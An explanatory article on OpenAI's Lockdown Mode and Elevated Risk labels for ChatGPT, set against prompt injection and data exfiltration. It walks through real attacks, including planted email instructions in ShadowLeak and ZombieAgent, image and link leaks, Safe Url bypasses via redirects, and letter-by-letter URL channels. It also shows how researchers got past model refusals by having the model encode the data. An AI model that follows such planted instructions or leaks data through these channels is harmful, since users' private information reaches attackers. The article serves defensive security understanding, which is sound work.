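# Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT

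## What OpenAI released and the attack it answers

Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels are two security features that OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, introduced on 13 February 2026. Both are defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system does something its user did not ask for. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that cuts or limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and to outside services, which makes private data harder to steal. Elevated Risk labels are warnings on features whose dangers the industry has not yet fully addressed, such as internet access for OpenAI's coding assistant Codex.

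### Instructions from a third party

Early chatbots took text only from the user. A conversation with ChatGPT today may also contain web pages, documents and emails, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the attack to that change. If text from a third party contains an instruction, the model may follow it. OpenAI compares this to phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades a person to hand over a password, except that prompt injection deceives the model.

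Two of OpenAI's examples show how much the damage can vary. In the first, a user asks for help finding an apartment, but the writer of one listing has planted text in it instructing the model to pick that listing whatever the user's criteria, so the user gets a poor recommendation. In the second, a user asks an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) to deal with the night's email, and one message leads the agent to find bank statements in the mailbox and send them to the attacker. Both users made innocent requests, and neither attacker had to break into an account. Lockdown Mode addresses the theft of the bank statements but offers little against the bad apartment advice, since *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, says that a hidden instruction can still make an answer wrong.

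The attacker's text can be invisible to a human reader. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a firm that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something the system will later read.

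A user who types instructions that coax a chatbot into breaking its maker's rules is jailbreaking it. Prompt injection is a different attack, and the user is its victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, insists on this distinction in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He complains that many developers now take the term to mean jailbreaking and then dismiss the problem, since a chatbot that recites a recipe for napalm mostly embarrasses the company that built it.

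### Why a model has no firm boundary

Willison modelled the name on SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to give a database commands. On a carelessly built website, an attacker can type a command into a form field, and the database executes it as though the site's programmers had written it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database can never interpret the input as a command.

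David C thinks the resemblance misleads people about how to fix the problem. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. The application combines its developers' instructions, the user's request and the contents of any page or file into one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for commands. An instruction on a web page therefore reaches the model in much the same form as one from the user, and whether the model follows it depends on tendencies it acquired in training.

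Developers can improve those tendencies. OpenAI trains its models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones, a line of research it calls Instruction Hierarchy, and other developers mark passages as data so that a model is less likely to act on them. David C regards all such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. Willison worries that a defence that worked in testing may fail on the next attempt, because a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions and an attacker has endless ways to phrase an instruction.

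Nobody has settled whether the weakness is permanent. David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, though this is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof. OpenAI calls the problem hard and open, but in the same 2025 article it set itself the goal of making systems as reliable as a trustworthy, security-savvy colleague. Neither claims that today's defences stop every attack, so the difference matters less than it might seem to someone designing a product in 2026. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and limiting what it can do.

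### The lethal trifecta and deterministic control

Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. It requires an outbound channel, which is any way for information to leave a conversation, such as a web request or a message sent through a connected email account. A system is open to this kind of theft when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

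The theft fails if any one of these is missing. A model that reads a hostile page but has no access to private data has nothing to leak. Even if it has private data and follows the hostile instruction, it cannot send the data out without an outbound channel. Users can easily combine all three, often without noticing. An email account comes close to supplying all three by itself, because it holds private correspondence, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies.

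By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which someone had demonstrated this type of attack. His list includes ChatGPT (April 2023), ChatGPT plugins (May 2023) and OpenAI's Operator agent (February 2025), as well as products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Lockdown Mode closes many such channels at once, in advance.

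Such a list is good evidence that the attack works but weak evidence of how often criminals use it, because most of the public cases come from researchers who reported what they found. Lockdown Mode was largely a precaution against a demonstrated weakness when OpenAI released it. Three months earlier, in November 2025, the company wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers, though it expected them to invest heavily in it.

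A filter that uses AI to look for malicious instructions has to estimate whether a passage is an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the passage until the estimate is wrong. Lockdown Mode instead relies on deterministic controls, which are restrictions that ordinary software enforces without depending on an AI model's judgement. For example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages in this mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that no live request leaves the company's controlled network during such browsing. If a hidden instruction causes the model to try to contact an attacker's website, the request will not reach it.

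David C had recommended safeguards of this sort two months before the launch. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode and singled out the same property, that its mechanisms do not rely on AI systems that an attacker could subvert in turn. He also considers the outbound channel by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the product much less useful. An assistant that could see no private data, or read nothing written by strangers, would help little with most office work.

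"Deterministic" describes how a restriction operates, not whether the product as a whole is certain to keep data safe. OpenAI declines to guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent exfiltration, partly because connected apps may leave a channel open.

### The releases of February and June 2026

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available in ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. Administrators could turn it on by creating a special role in the workspace settings and assigning people to it. OpenAI described the mode as an addition to ChatGPT's existing protections, including a check on web addresses that might carry data out. It said a consumer version would follow "in the coming months".

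The Elevated Risk labels appeared the same day in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. OpenAI already gave users guidance about risky features, and the labels standardized that guidance for what the company called a short list of existing capabilities.

Lockdown Mode removes capabilities, so even an attacker who fools the model loses many of the ways to get data out. An Elevated Risk label leaves the capability in place and gives the user information to help decide whether to use it.

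On 4 June 2026 OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts and to self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts, which customers set up themselves. Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* lists the personal plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Holders of these accounts can turn the mode on in their own security settings without an administrator. The announcement did not change the Elevated Risk labels.

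OpenAI's statements differ slightly on how complete the June release was. The update at the head of the February announcement describes the mode as "rolling out", while OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) for the same day list it as available to all logged-in users. In early December, the help page still described availability as depending on the account, the workspace and the current rollout. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular account has the mode can check its settings.

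Several press reports treated the June rollout of Lockdown Mode as its first release, including Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026), which called it "a new security setting" and did not mention February. Willison wrote that OpenAI had "first teased" the mode in February and that it had only just gone live.

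Dating the launch to June is a mistake. OpenAI's announcement of 13 February described the mode as already available on the four organisational plans, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* reported the same three days later. On 21 February, Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of which features the mode disabled and why. Both reports rest on OpenAI's word, but companies do not usually publish instructions for administrators about a setting they cannot yet use. Mascellino's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (2026) gave the order of events correctly in June. The error is understandable, since most journalists and independent developers have personal accounts and could not try the mode until June.

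### A wider group of intended users

Between the two releases, OpenAI changed its description of who should use Lockdown Mode. In February it said the mode was for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. A capable attacker might single out these people by name. OpenAI added that most users did not need the mode.

The June update was aimed at people and teams who want a more conservative ChatGPT when they work with sensitive information or connected features. It also covered times when a user is willing to give up some functions for stricter limits, which suggests that someone might turn the mode on for one task and leave it off for another. Under the June description, an accountant at a small firm would have good reason to turn it on when she uploads a client's tax records, though the February text hardly described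 users like her.

The new description is wider, but OpenAI's help page still says that the mode is "not intended for everyone" and names people and organisations that handle sensitive data as intended users. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, combined the older and newer descriptions in a post that Willison quoted. He wrote that people may have an elevated risk because of who they are, the work they do or the data it involves, and argued that the loss of functions is worth accepting for people at such risk.

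OpenAI's update gave no reason for the change of wording. Part of it surely follows from the new audience, as few people with free accounts run prominent organisations. On 15 May, three weeks before the June release, OpenAI had also begun to let Pro subscribers in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and ask about their spending, debts and investments, so the model could now have access to the bank history of someone with no public profile.

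## How a hidden instruction can carry private data out of a chat

Data theft through prompt injection has four stages: an outsider's text enters the conversation, the model follows an instruction in that text, the model gathers private data, and a request carries the data to the attacker.

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a building firm uploads a draft contract to ChatGPT. The draft contains her firm's confidential bid of $4.2 million. She asks ChatGPT to compare it with a standard contract on a public web page, unaware that someone has hidden an instruction in the page.

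### How the attacker reaches the bid

The manager herself brings the hostile text into the conversation by asking for the comparison. The attacker does not have to own the web page. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes how its researchers set up test blogs and left instructions in the comments. The model that ChatGPT used for browsing followed those instructions when it summarised the blogs. The researchers also built websites on obscure subjects and got them into search results, so a user could encounter a hostile instruction just by asking ChatGPT about one of those subjects.

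The model then has to act on the text, and often it does not. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of fail at this point because safety training leads the model to refuse. It gives no figures, and attacks that succeeded unnoticed would be missing from the count. It also reports that attackers have adapted, and that the most effective attempts now resemble social engineering, using a plausible story instead of a blunt order. The hidden text on the contract page, for example, might look like a routine step in comparing prices.

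In this example, the manager has already uploaded the contract to the chat. In other cases the model has to retrieve the data from elsewhere. ChatGPT may have access to connected apps, earlier conversations and its memories, which are facts it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack of this kind, which he describes in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The victim used ChatGPT only to visit a web page. Instructions on the page led the model to fetch the victim's email through a plugin (an add-on that connected ChatGPT to another service), summarise it, and send the summary out through a second plugin meant for browsing.

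Until that last step, the bid stays in the conversation where the manager put it, even if the model is already following the hidden instruction.

### How a web address carries the figure

A web address can include text after the site's name for the site to use, such as search terms. A browser sends this text to the site's server when it requests the page, and servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. The hidden instruction gets the model to request an address on the attacker's site with private information attached to the end. In the manager's case, the model would attach the bid of 4.2 million, and the attacker could then read it in the server's log.

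The leak works even if the server sends nothing useful back. If the page does not exist and the request returns an error, the server's log still records the figure. Every live web request sends information to whoever runs the server. ChatGPT could therefore give the manager a flawless comparison, with no sign of anything odd, and still have leaked her bid.

Lockdown Mode therefore concentrates on what OpenAI calls "the final stage of data exfiltration". The earlier stages are mostly things the manager wants, since ChatGPT has to read both contracts to compare them. A stored copy of the web page would still contain the hidden instruction, but the browsing request containing her bid would not reach the stranger's server. The theft has to be prevented by this stage because neither the manager nor OpenAI can delete her bid from the stranger's log.

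OpenAI's engineers describe the same idea in terms from traditional security work. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The contract page is a source, and each of ChatGPT's several outbound channels is a sink.

### The outbound channels

The channels differ in how much the user can see and where the request starts. An employer's security tools may be able to inspect a request from an employee's laptop, but they cannot inspect one that OpenAI's servers make on her behalf.

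| Outbound channel | What the user sees | Where the request starts |
|---|---|---|
| Link that the user clicks | The link, though perhaps not its full address | The user's device |
| Image in an answer | An image, possibly too small to notice | The user's device |
| Link preview in a messaging app | The preview, once the request has gone | Often the messaging company's servers |
| Page that an agent fetches | Possibly nothing | OpenAI's servers |
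| Code running in Canvas | A request for confirmation if OpenAI does not know the destination | The user's device |
| Code running in Codex cloud | A work log to review | OpenAI's servers |
| Write action in an app | An approval prompt, depending on the settings | OpenAI's servers |

A link carries data out only if the manager clicks it. The model writes the bid into the link's address and presents the link as, say, a source for the comparison. She might notice, but a link usually displays a short label and few people inspect the address behind it. She may also be less suspicious of a link in an answer from ChatGPT. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* reported in May 2026 that, in tests, links planted in a web page appeared in ChatGPT's summary of the page with nothing to show where they had come from.

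An image can leak data without a click, because the browser has to request it from the site where it is stored in order to display it. Permiso, a security company, found that ChatGPT's web interface loaded images from a page it had summarised. The attacker's server then recorded the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the type of browser and the time the answer appeared. The researchers had fixed the image addresses in advance, so the test leaked nothing from the conversation itself. OpenAI could not reproduce the first report. It classified a revised one as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported.

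Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch a linked page to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that this preview makes the same kind of request as a click, so a user's data can leak as soon as an AI agent's reply arrives in one of these apps. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed under its default Telegram settings. The finding concerns agents in messaging apps, not ChatGPT's own website, but it shows that the software displaying an answer can leak data in a way the agent's developer never considered.

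When ChatGPT opens a page, whether for a quick search or a long research task, the request normally comes from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser. The interface may not show which address the model requested. ShadowLeak, described below, sent data out through such requests.

Code can send data wherever its environment allows. In canvas, a workspace beside the chat, ChatGPT can write a program or web page and run a preview of it in the user's browser. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* warns that a preview can send information the user has shared with ChatGPT to a third party. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before the preview contacts a third party unknown to OpenAI, and in Enterprise workspaces network access for this code is off by default. Outside researchers have also found flaws in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code for data analysis, and such a flaw can create a channel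 that OpenAI did not intend.

Codex can run coding tasks in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the theft of code and secrets among the risks of letting it go online during these tasks. The setup scripts have full internet access, but access is off by default once the agent starts work. A developer who turns it on can limit Codex to an allowlist of sites and block the types of request normally used for uploading. Blocking those requests would do little to protect a secret as short as the manager's bid, because an ordinary request for a page can include the figure in the web address.

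A write action can move much more data because it puts the data in the content of a message or file. An attacker might have the model email the whole contract to a stranger or put the bid in a calendar invitation. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* confirms that requests from ChatGPT's apps and connectors come from networks that OpenAI operates. The outside service then delivers the message as it would any other.

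A user's settings determine what she sees of a write action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the strictest option makes ChatGPT ask before it reads from an app or changes anything there, and another requires it to ask only before making changes. A looser option approves low-risk actions automatically. The loosest, available for some individual apps and accounts, allows all supported actions without further prompts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. A prompt helps only if the user reads it closely enough to spot a recipient she does not know. Still, a sent email usually leaves a copy in the mailbox, which gives her more evidence than a page request would.

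### The image leak of 2023

The image channel was the first of these to cause ChatGPT serious trouble. Roman Samoilenko found it in late March 2023, and Willison (2023) described his version that April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. It used a one-pixel image and depended on the victim copying text from a hostile website, which secretly added instructions to the copied text, and pasting it into ChatGPT.

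Rehberger independently found the same weakness a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. Plugins then made it more dangerous because ChatGPT could fetch the hostile text itself, so the victim no longer had to paste it. In *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), Rehberger showed that a web page could take over a chat and send the conversation's earlier contents to an outside server inside an image address. He had warned OpenAI that plugins would have this effect. The company replied that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no change.

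Microsoft took a different view of the same problem in Bing Chat and had applied a general block on loading images by May 2023, as Rehberger recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI took until December to act. Rehberger could still steal a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration that month, and the next day he noticed that something had changed.

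ChatGPT's web app now checked with an OpenAI server whether an image address was safe before loading the image, an early form of the check that OpenAI calls Safe Url. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called it a step in the right direction and listed its gaps. The iPhone app did not have the check. On the web, some images from unfamiliar sites still loaded, and Rehberger could leak a few characters by using a separate image for each one. Nine of the 36 letters and digits he tried got through. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked" and wondered why OpenAI had not simply blocked all images from outside sites.

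Nine characters out of 36 would be a minor remaining leak for a long document, but the manager's bid comes down to two digits. A narrow channel matters more when the secret is short, which is a good argument for closing the channel completely when the data is sensitive enough. Lockdown Mode, under which ChatGPT may not display images in its ordinary answers, is closer to Microsoft's 2023 solution than to OpenAI's. According to Embrace The Red, ordinary ChatGPT received further fixes around August 2025.

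### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, an agent OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to private accounts such as Gmail. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found that a single email could make the agent leak information from the user's mailbox, an attack they named ShadowLeak.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins with an email made to look like routine office correspondence, containing instructions in text too small or too pale for a person to see. When the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's messages, the agent reads the hostile email along with the rest. It finds an employee's name and home address in a genuine message from the personnel department, and requests a web address on the attacker's server with those details attached. The user does not click on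 anything, and the interface does not show the request.

The model classified the researchers' first, direct instructions as malicious and refused them. Even after they got it to treat the task as legitimate, it would not open a suspicious address or left out the personal details. They succeeded by having the model convert the details into a coded string, claiming that this would protect them. The part of the system that carried out the request then received only what looked like harmless characters. A check for private data has to detect it in whatever form the model gives it, which is unnecessary if the request itself is blocked.

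Radware reports that the final version of its attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI later published an extract from an attack email that matches Radware's almost word for word. It tested the email with the same user request and reported a 50% success rate. The two figures may describe slightly different versions of the attack, since Radware had several, and neither company says how many trials it ran. The difference hardly matters to the mailbox's owner, because an attacker can send a second email for free.

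The earlier image attacks sent data out through the victim's browser. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's own cloud, where an employer's web filters and monitoring software could not detect it. Radware (2025) announced it as the first such flaw in ChatGPT that needed no click. The use of OpenAI's own infrastructure was new. Rehberger's plugin demonstration two years earlier had also avoided the victim's browser, but it sent data out through an outside company's browsing service.

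By 2025 ChatGPT limited which image addresses it would load, but Radware's researchers saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open. The image restriction therefore didn't stop an attacker from using Deep Research to send out data from a mailbox. Radware expects the same method to work through other connected services, including file storage, calendars and Microsoft Teams, though it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

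The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware made it public on 18 September and later described a related attack, ZombieAgent.

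## How ordinary ChatGPT checks links before opening them

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT can open live web pages, but it checks an address before fetching it automatically. OpenAI calls this check Safe Url. Some version of it has existed since December 2023, and in January 2026 OpenAI explained the current design in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI designed it to guard against an attacker who can put text where the model will read it and can see a web server's log, but cannot otherwise see the conversation. The check is meant only to stop an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself".

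### A lookup in an index of public addresses

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Any address it has recorded existed on the public web independently of anything a user told ChatGPT, so it is much less likely to contain the user's secrets.

When the model proposes to open a page or load an image, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the page or image loads automatically. If not, the system either tells the model to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with a third party. The warning shows the address, which the user can copy or open anyway.

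The address must exactly match one in the index. A bookshop's page about a novel may be in the index, but the same address with someone's phone number attached will not be. The system does not need to recognise the phone number as private, so the lookup would also fail if the number were encoded, as in ShadowLeak.

Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats an address the user types into a message as safe for the rest of that chat. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* says that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to sites that have opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI. The page gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car and receives a link to a search for cars in London. The link is useful, but it also reveals to the car site where the user lives. Because that is a leak only if the user minds, ChatGPT has good reason to ask.

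OpenAI applies Safe Url to pages and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Canvas and the applications that run inside ChatGPT have a related protection, a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Safe Url does not apply to an email that ChatGPT sends through a connected account, because the data travels in the message rather than in a web address.

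### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

OpenAI rejected the simpler design of letting ChatGPT open only well-known websites, for two reasons. One is that many reputable sites have redirects, which are addresses that immediately forward visitors elsewhere. If ChatGPT checked only the first site's name, it could approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server.

Researchers had already done this to ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the check always approved addresses at bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing gives each search result its own bing.com address, which forwards visitors to the site. Tenable's researchers used the Bing addresses of their own sites, and ChatGPT loaded images from them that it would otherwise have blocked. They sent OpenAI the details in December 2024, asked for updates six times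 by early March, and published the flaw before it was fixed. Rehberger also found a way past the earlier check. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who wrote a document that ChatGPT analysed could obtain the user's past chat history.

OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more websites than a short list could hold. A strict list would cause frequent false alarms, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them without thinking. The index should reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them, because a harmless page that the crawler has not yet found will also fail the lookup. OpenAI does not report in its post how often users see the warning. The frequency matters because the protection partly depends on people still reading the warning.

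The index also has to be independent of the conversation. An older version of the check approved an address if it had already appeared in the chat, which kept the model from composing a new address with a secret in it. But Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that this check accepted any string in the text the user had supplied, including custom instructions, which are standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. An attacker who managed to alter those instructions could get his own addresses approved by adding them there.

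### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's first response to ShadowLeak had a similar weakness. It allowed ChatGPT to open a link only exactly as received, with nothing added to the end.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how the company's researchers got data out without modifying any address. Their hostile email contained ready-made addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and the model spelled out the stolen information by opening them one after another. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers, and the attack only required the user to ask ChatGPT to do something with a Gmail account.

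Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, and three days later submitted an improved version with a stated success rate of 100%. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. An address that an attacker invents and sends only by email will not be in the index. OpenAI set out the same principle in its blog post six weeks after the fix.

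Goodin sees the episode as part of a cycle in which a company blocks one technique and researchers revive the attack with a small change. He compares this to building a highway guardrail after a compact car crashes, without allowing for larger vehicles. Pascal Geenens of Radware told him that guardrails are "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but the description fits the ban on modifying addresses well. It fits the index less well, because the index blocks any newly composed address, however an attacker got the model to write it, and so deals with a whole class of attacks.

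Other parts of ZombieAgent had less to do with links. The researchers used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by making memory unavailable in a chat once ChatGPT had used a connected app, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the app. The planted instructions made ChatGPT return to the attacker's email whenever the user wrote a message, so one file could cause leaks in every later conversation. The researchers also altered the medical history ChatGPT had stored, which led it to give harmful advice. Safe Url could interrupt the leaks but would not prevent the harmful advice.

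### How much a choice of address can reveal

The lookup stops the model from writing a secret into a new address. The model can still choose among existing addresses, and its choice reveals information to any outsider who can see it.

If the model can open any one of *n* permitted addresses, and the attacker sees which one it opened, the request carries up to log₂(*n*) bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two addresses give 1 bit, and thirty-six, one for each letter and digit, give about 5.2 bits. A series of *k* requests that the attacker sees in order carries up to *k* times as much.

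An address that the model composes freely can carry far more data than a choice among fixed pages. Two hundred letters and digits carry about 1,030 bits in a single request. Sending the same text through 36 fixed pages, one for each letter or digit, would take 200 requests. A 20,000-character contract would take 20,000 requests, but a price or a short password would take only a few.

An attacker can send more data per request by using more pages. With 4,096 pages, each request carries 12 bits. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that an attacker could go well beyond single characters and teach the model a vocabulary of thousands of addresses. All of them would have to be in OpenAI's index, an obstacle the ZombieAgent researchers did not face when they reported their attack. But Rehberger thinks a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 pages in the index already. He described the letter-by-letter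 method in 2023, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that this route remains.

He proposed that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second request within that time never reaches the website, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

These measures would considerably reduce the leak but not end it. Suppose the attacker has 36 pages, the model can visit each only once, and the requests arrive in no reliable order. The attacker then learns only which pages the model opened, which is at most 36 bits for the whole session, or about seven characters. That is still enough to leak a four-digit code, which needs just over 13 bits.

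The method has worked against Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which had a similar gap. Claude's tool for fetching pages could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes an exception that Ayush Paul discovered: the tool could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that led Claude through such links letter by letter, revealing the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it then removed the exception. Paul could generate new links as he needed them, but to attack ChatGPT this way, he would have had to get his pages into its index beforehand.

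### The contract example

In the building firm's case, the standard contract is on a public page whose address is probably in the index, so ChatGPT opens the page without asking the manager and reads the hidden instruction along with the contract. Safe Url does not prevent this, and OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

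If the instruction leads the model to attach her bid to an address on the attacker's server, the lookup fails because the crawler has never recorded that address. ChatGPT then tries something else or shows her the warning. She will presumably refuse to open the link if she can see her 4.2 million figure in it. If the model has encoded the figure, the link will look like many ordinary ones, and she may well open it to get on with her work.

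The attacker could also use a blog with a hundred old posts, all in the index, and assign each one a number from 00 to 99. The model would then reveal the digits 42 by opening post 42. A choice among a hundred pages carries about 6.6 bits, which is enough for both digits of the bid if the attacker already knows that it is in the single-digit millions. The post has been public for years and its address contains nothing private, so the lookup succeeds and the manager sees no warning. The attacker still has to get the model to cooperate and then find its visit in the server's log, which is not hard if the blog has no other readers. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT would read a stored copy of the post instead, so the server would have no visit to record.

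### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

In March 2026, OpenAI's engineers gave a broader argument for this kind of protection. They began with attackers' turn to social engineering, which means manipulating people through plausible stories and false authority. Early prompt injections could be as crude as a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. By contrast, in the ShadowLeak-style email that OpenAI published, the attacker assures the assistant that it has full authorisation to process employee profiles.

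OpenAI says that "AI firewalls", filters that screen incoming text for malicious instructions, usually miss fully developed attacks, although many security specialists recommend them. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and the firewall often lacks the necessary context. The same request to send a new employee's details to a compliance service could be routine at one company and theft at another.

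OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker or make threats. A sensible employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually get past them, so it also uses software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. This limits the damage if a worker is deceived. OpenAI recommends that developers give an agent the same controls that a human in its position would have. In ChatGPT, dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data should therefore not happen silently.

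David C's advice to treat a model as a confusable deputy leads to much the same design, though he starts from the way models process text. OpenAI is more hopeful about models and expects a maximally intelligent one to resist social engineering better than a person does, but it adds that relying on this will not always be feasible or affordable. Its argument for limits outside the model therefore holds even if training keeps improving.

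The comparison with refunds works less well for information. An employer that caps refunds at $50 knows the most it can lose on each one. Limiting how many bits can leave a conversation doesn't cap the loss in the same way, because the building firm could lose a contract over two leaked digits and lose nothing if twenty pages of standard clauses leaked. The warning about unverified links is also weak because it leaves the decision to a person, who can be deceived by social engineering.

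### Rehberger's assessment

Rehberger had been pressing OpenAI about this channel since 2023, and he welcomed the paper and the company's openness in publishing it. On Embrace The Red, he called the protections "a significant improvement". He thinks attacks have become more complex to carry out, but that the problem is not solved.

He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build features without it, as happened with the Mac and iPhone apps, which at first lacked the earlier version. PromptArmor described a similar gap in the OpenAI platform where outside developers review logs from their own AI applications. An application could flag a malicious answer and block it before the user saw it. But when a developer opened the flagged conversation to investigate, the log viewer could load the image in that answer and send the user's data to the attacker.

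## What Lockdown Mode turns off and what it leaves on

Safe Url checks web addresses one at a time and lets many through. Lockdown Mode removes whole types of request, so there is no need to decide whether a particular address is suspicious. OpenAI's help page, as of early December 2026, lists six capabilities that Lockdown Mode disables or limits. Connected apps follow separate rules that depend on the account type.

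| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Outbound channel affected | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads stored copies only | Page requests from OpenAI's servers | Current news and prices, and pages with no stored copy |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT "may not" show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web | Image loads by the user's browser | Photographs, maps and other pictures from websites |
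| Deep Research | Off | Long series of page requests from OpenAI's servers | Long research reports, including shopping research |
| Agent Mode | Off | Page requests, and anything the agent types into a website | Having ChatGPT carry out tasks on websites |
| Canvas networking | The user cannot approve network access for code | Requests from code running in the user's browser | Previews that need data from another site |
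| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files for data analysis | Requests to the server that holds the file | Giving ChatGPT a link to a data file instead of the file itself |

OpenAI does not say which channel each restriction closes. In June, The Next Web explained this for browsing requests and images. For the other four features, the channel can be inferred from how the feature works.

OpenAI turns Deep Research off entirely in Lockdown Mode, though the feature could in principle work from stored pages, as ordinary browsing does in this mode. In the February announcement, OpenAI said it disables some features entirely when it "can't provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". It did not apply that reason to Deep Research by name, but ShadowLeak makes the choice understandable.

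Agent Mode could not do much with stored pages anyway. It lets ChatGPT operate websites by clicking buttons and filling in forms, and it could not book a table through a stored copy of a restaurant's page. Forms could also leak more text than fits in a web address. For example, an agent could paste a whole contract into a comment box on an attacker's site.

In ordinary ChatGPT, code from Canvas can contact an unfamiliar site if the user approves. Lockdown Mode removes the option to approve. OpenAI's ordinary warnings are weaker because they leave the decision to the user.

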